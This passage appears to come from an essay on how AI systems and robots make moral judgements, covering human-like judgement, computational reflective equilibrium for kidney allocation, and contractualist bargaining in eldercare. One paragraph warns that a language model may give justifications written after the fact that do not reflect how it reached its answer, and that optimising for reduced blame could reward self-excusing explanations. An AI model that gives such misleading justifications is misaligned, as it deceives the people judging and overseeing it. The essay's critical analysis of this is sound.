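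Chatbots can also appear to deliberate when they don't. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes research in which chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial, always putting human safety before goals such as education or protecting the environment. David Kidd, one of the researchers, worries that people who see a chatbot call a choice difficult will trust it to think carefully.

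These experiments measure whether a justification lowers listeners' blame, and a false one might lower it just as much. HERA's report of a failed condition has to match its reasoning, but a language model can write a justification after reaching its answer some other way. So a developer who measures success by lower blame could end up with a machine that is better at excusing itself.

### The case for judging as people do

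One argument for building machines that judge as people do is that people who live and work with them need to know what to expect. A nurse can't read the code of a robot on her ward, but she can predict what it will do if it follows norms she knows. A second argument is about trust. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), say that AI can do little good if the public won't use it, and that people are more likely to trust a system that is sensitive to their rights and moral concerns. A third is that a machine needs shared norms to cooperate with people. Dennis and colleagues expect people to ostracise a machine that lacks these norms, which would prevent it from doing its job.

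None of these arguments requires a machine to match people's verdicts in every case. A simple public rule can be easier to predict than a faithful copy of human judgement, which would vary with the details of each case. Traffic lights, for example, are highly predictable and make no moral judgements. The work on justifications also suggests that people can still trust a machine when they disagree with it. Human-like judgement has its clearest advantage in situations that no rule covers, because people will then expect the robot to recognise what matters without being told.

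The objections draw on the evidence in the previous sections. People protect criminals less than others, may blame someone more because they dislike him, and judge sacrificing a person less harshly when it is done with a trapdoor rather than a push. Some of these patterns may be defensible, but a machine that copied all of them would also copy the mistakes and repeat them far more often than any one person could.

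People also disagree. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 33% of participants thought diverting the train was impermissible. A machine that follows the majority would overrule that third every time. A machine that diverts the train in two cases out of three would match the split in the population, but it would treat identical cases differently. The deeper objection is that even complete agreement would only show what people think, and everyone in a society may accept an unjust practice.

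This last objection is correct, but it doesn't provide a designer with an alternative. Philosophers also test their theories against judgements about cases, so a machine built on a theory would still depend on human judgements, but indirectly and from fewer people. A designer still needs a way to correct people's judgements without discarding them.

### Computational reflective equilibrium

Awad and colleagues base their approach on reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which a person compares her principles with her judgements of particular cases and, where they conflict, revises one or the other until they fit together. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as code or formulas, measure the judgements of representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on a growing set of test cases.

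The main example is the allocation of donated kidneys. A program might start from the principle of arranging as many transplants as possible. Several allocations may achieve the maximum but give kidneys to different people, so the program breaks ties using features that people consider relevant, such as the patients' general health. Researchers then run it on patient data and may find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. This conflicts with a judgement about fairness that nobody had written down, so the researchers formalise that judgement, revise the program and test it again.

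The method can include a correction to the public's answers. Awad and colleagues suggest asking people which features of a kidney patient should matter, estimating the weights from their choices between pairs of patients, and adjusting the weights towards what people would choose if they were informed and unbiased. For example, most people don't know how unpleasant dialysis is, and telling them might change their answers. This works better for ignorance than for bias, because someone must first decide which preferences count as biases.

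Age is a hard case for reflective equilibrium. A German commission on self-driving cars ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, whereas the public is typically willing to spare the young over the old. The public's preference may be a prejudice, or the commission may have overlooked the years of life that a child would lose. Reflective equilibrium requires a revision somewhere but doesn't determine which view to revise. Two teams could start from the same conflict, revise different views and each reach a coherent system.

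The procedure is still better than copying because designers have to state their principles precisely, can discover a harmful side effect before anyone deploys the system, and have a record of what they changed and why. But the procedure can justify a machine's judgements only to the extent that the recorded reasons are good.

### Guiding AI by what people would agree to

A different reply is resource-rational contractualism, the proposal that an AI system, too, should approximate the agreement that the people affected would reach under good conditions. On this view, disagreement is the normal starting point, since people who want the same thing don't need to bargain.

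Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman at home, and her daughter asks it to report every skipped dose of medicine. The mother values her privacy. A robot that followed the majority would do whatever most people thought right, regardless of what these two want. A contractualist robot might simulate a bargain between them and propose telling the daughter only after two missed days in a row. It could also ask them both whether they accept this, and their answers would be better evidence of agreement than any simulation. Simulated bargaining is most useful when there is no time to ask, but wrong guesses also do the most damage in those cases.

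The terms that people would accept also depend on what happens if they refuse. If the mother can't manage without her daughter's help, she may agree to give up all her privacy. A robot that accurately predicted this bargain and acted on it would enforce the daughter's advantage. The proposal avoids this problem by requiring fair bargaining conditions, but experiments on how people judge can't establish which conditions are fair. That standard comes from contractualist philosophy, and someone who rejects contractualism need not accept it.

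One advantage of using an imagined agreement as a reason is that the person can dispute it. If the robot tells the mother that it reported her because she would have agreed to it, she can reply that she would not have, which gives the robot evidence that its model of her was wrong.
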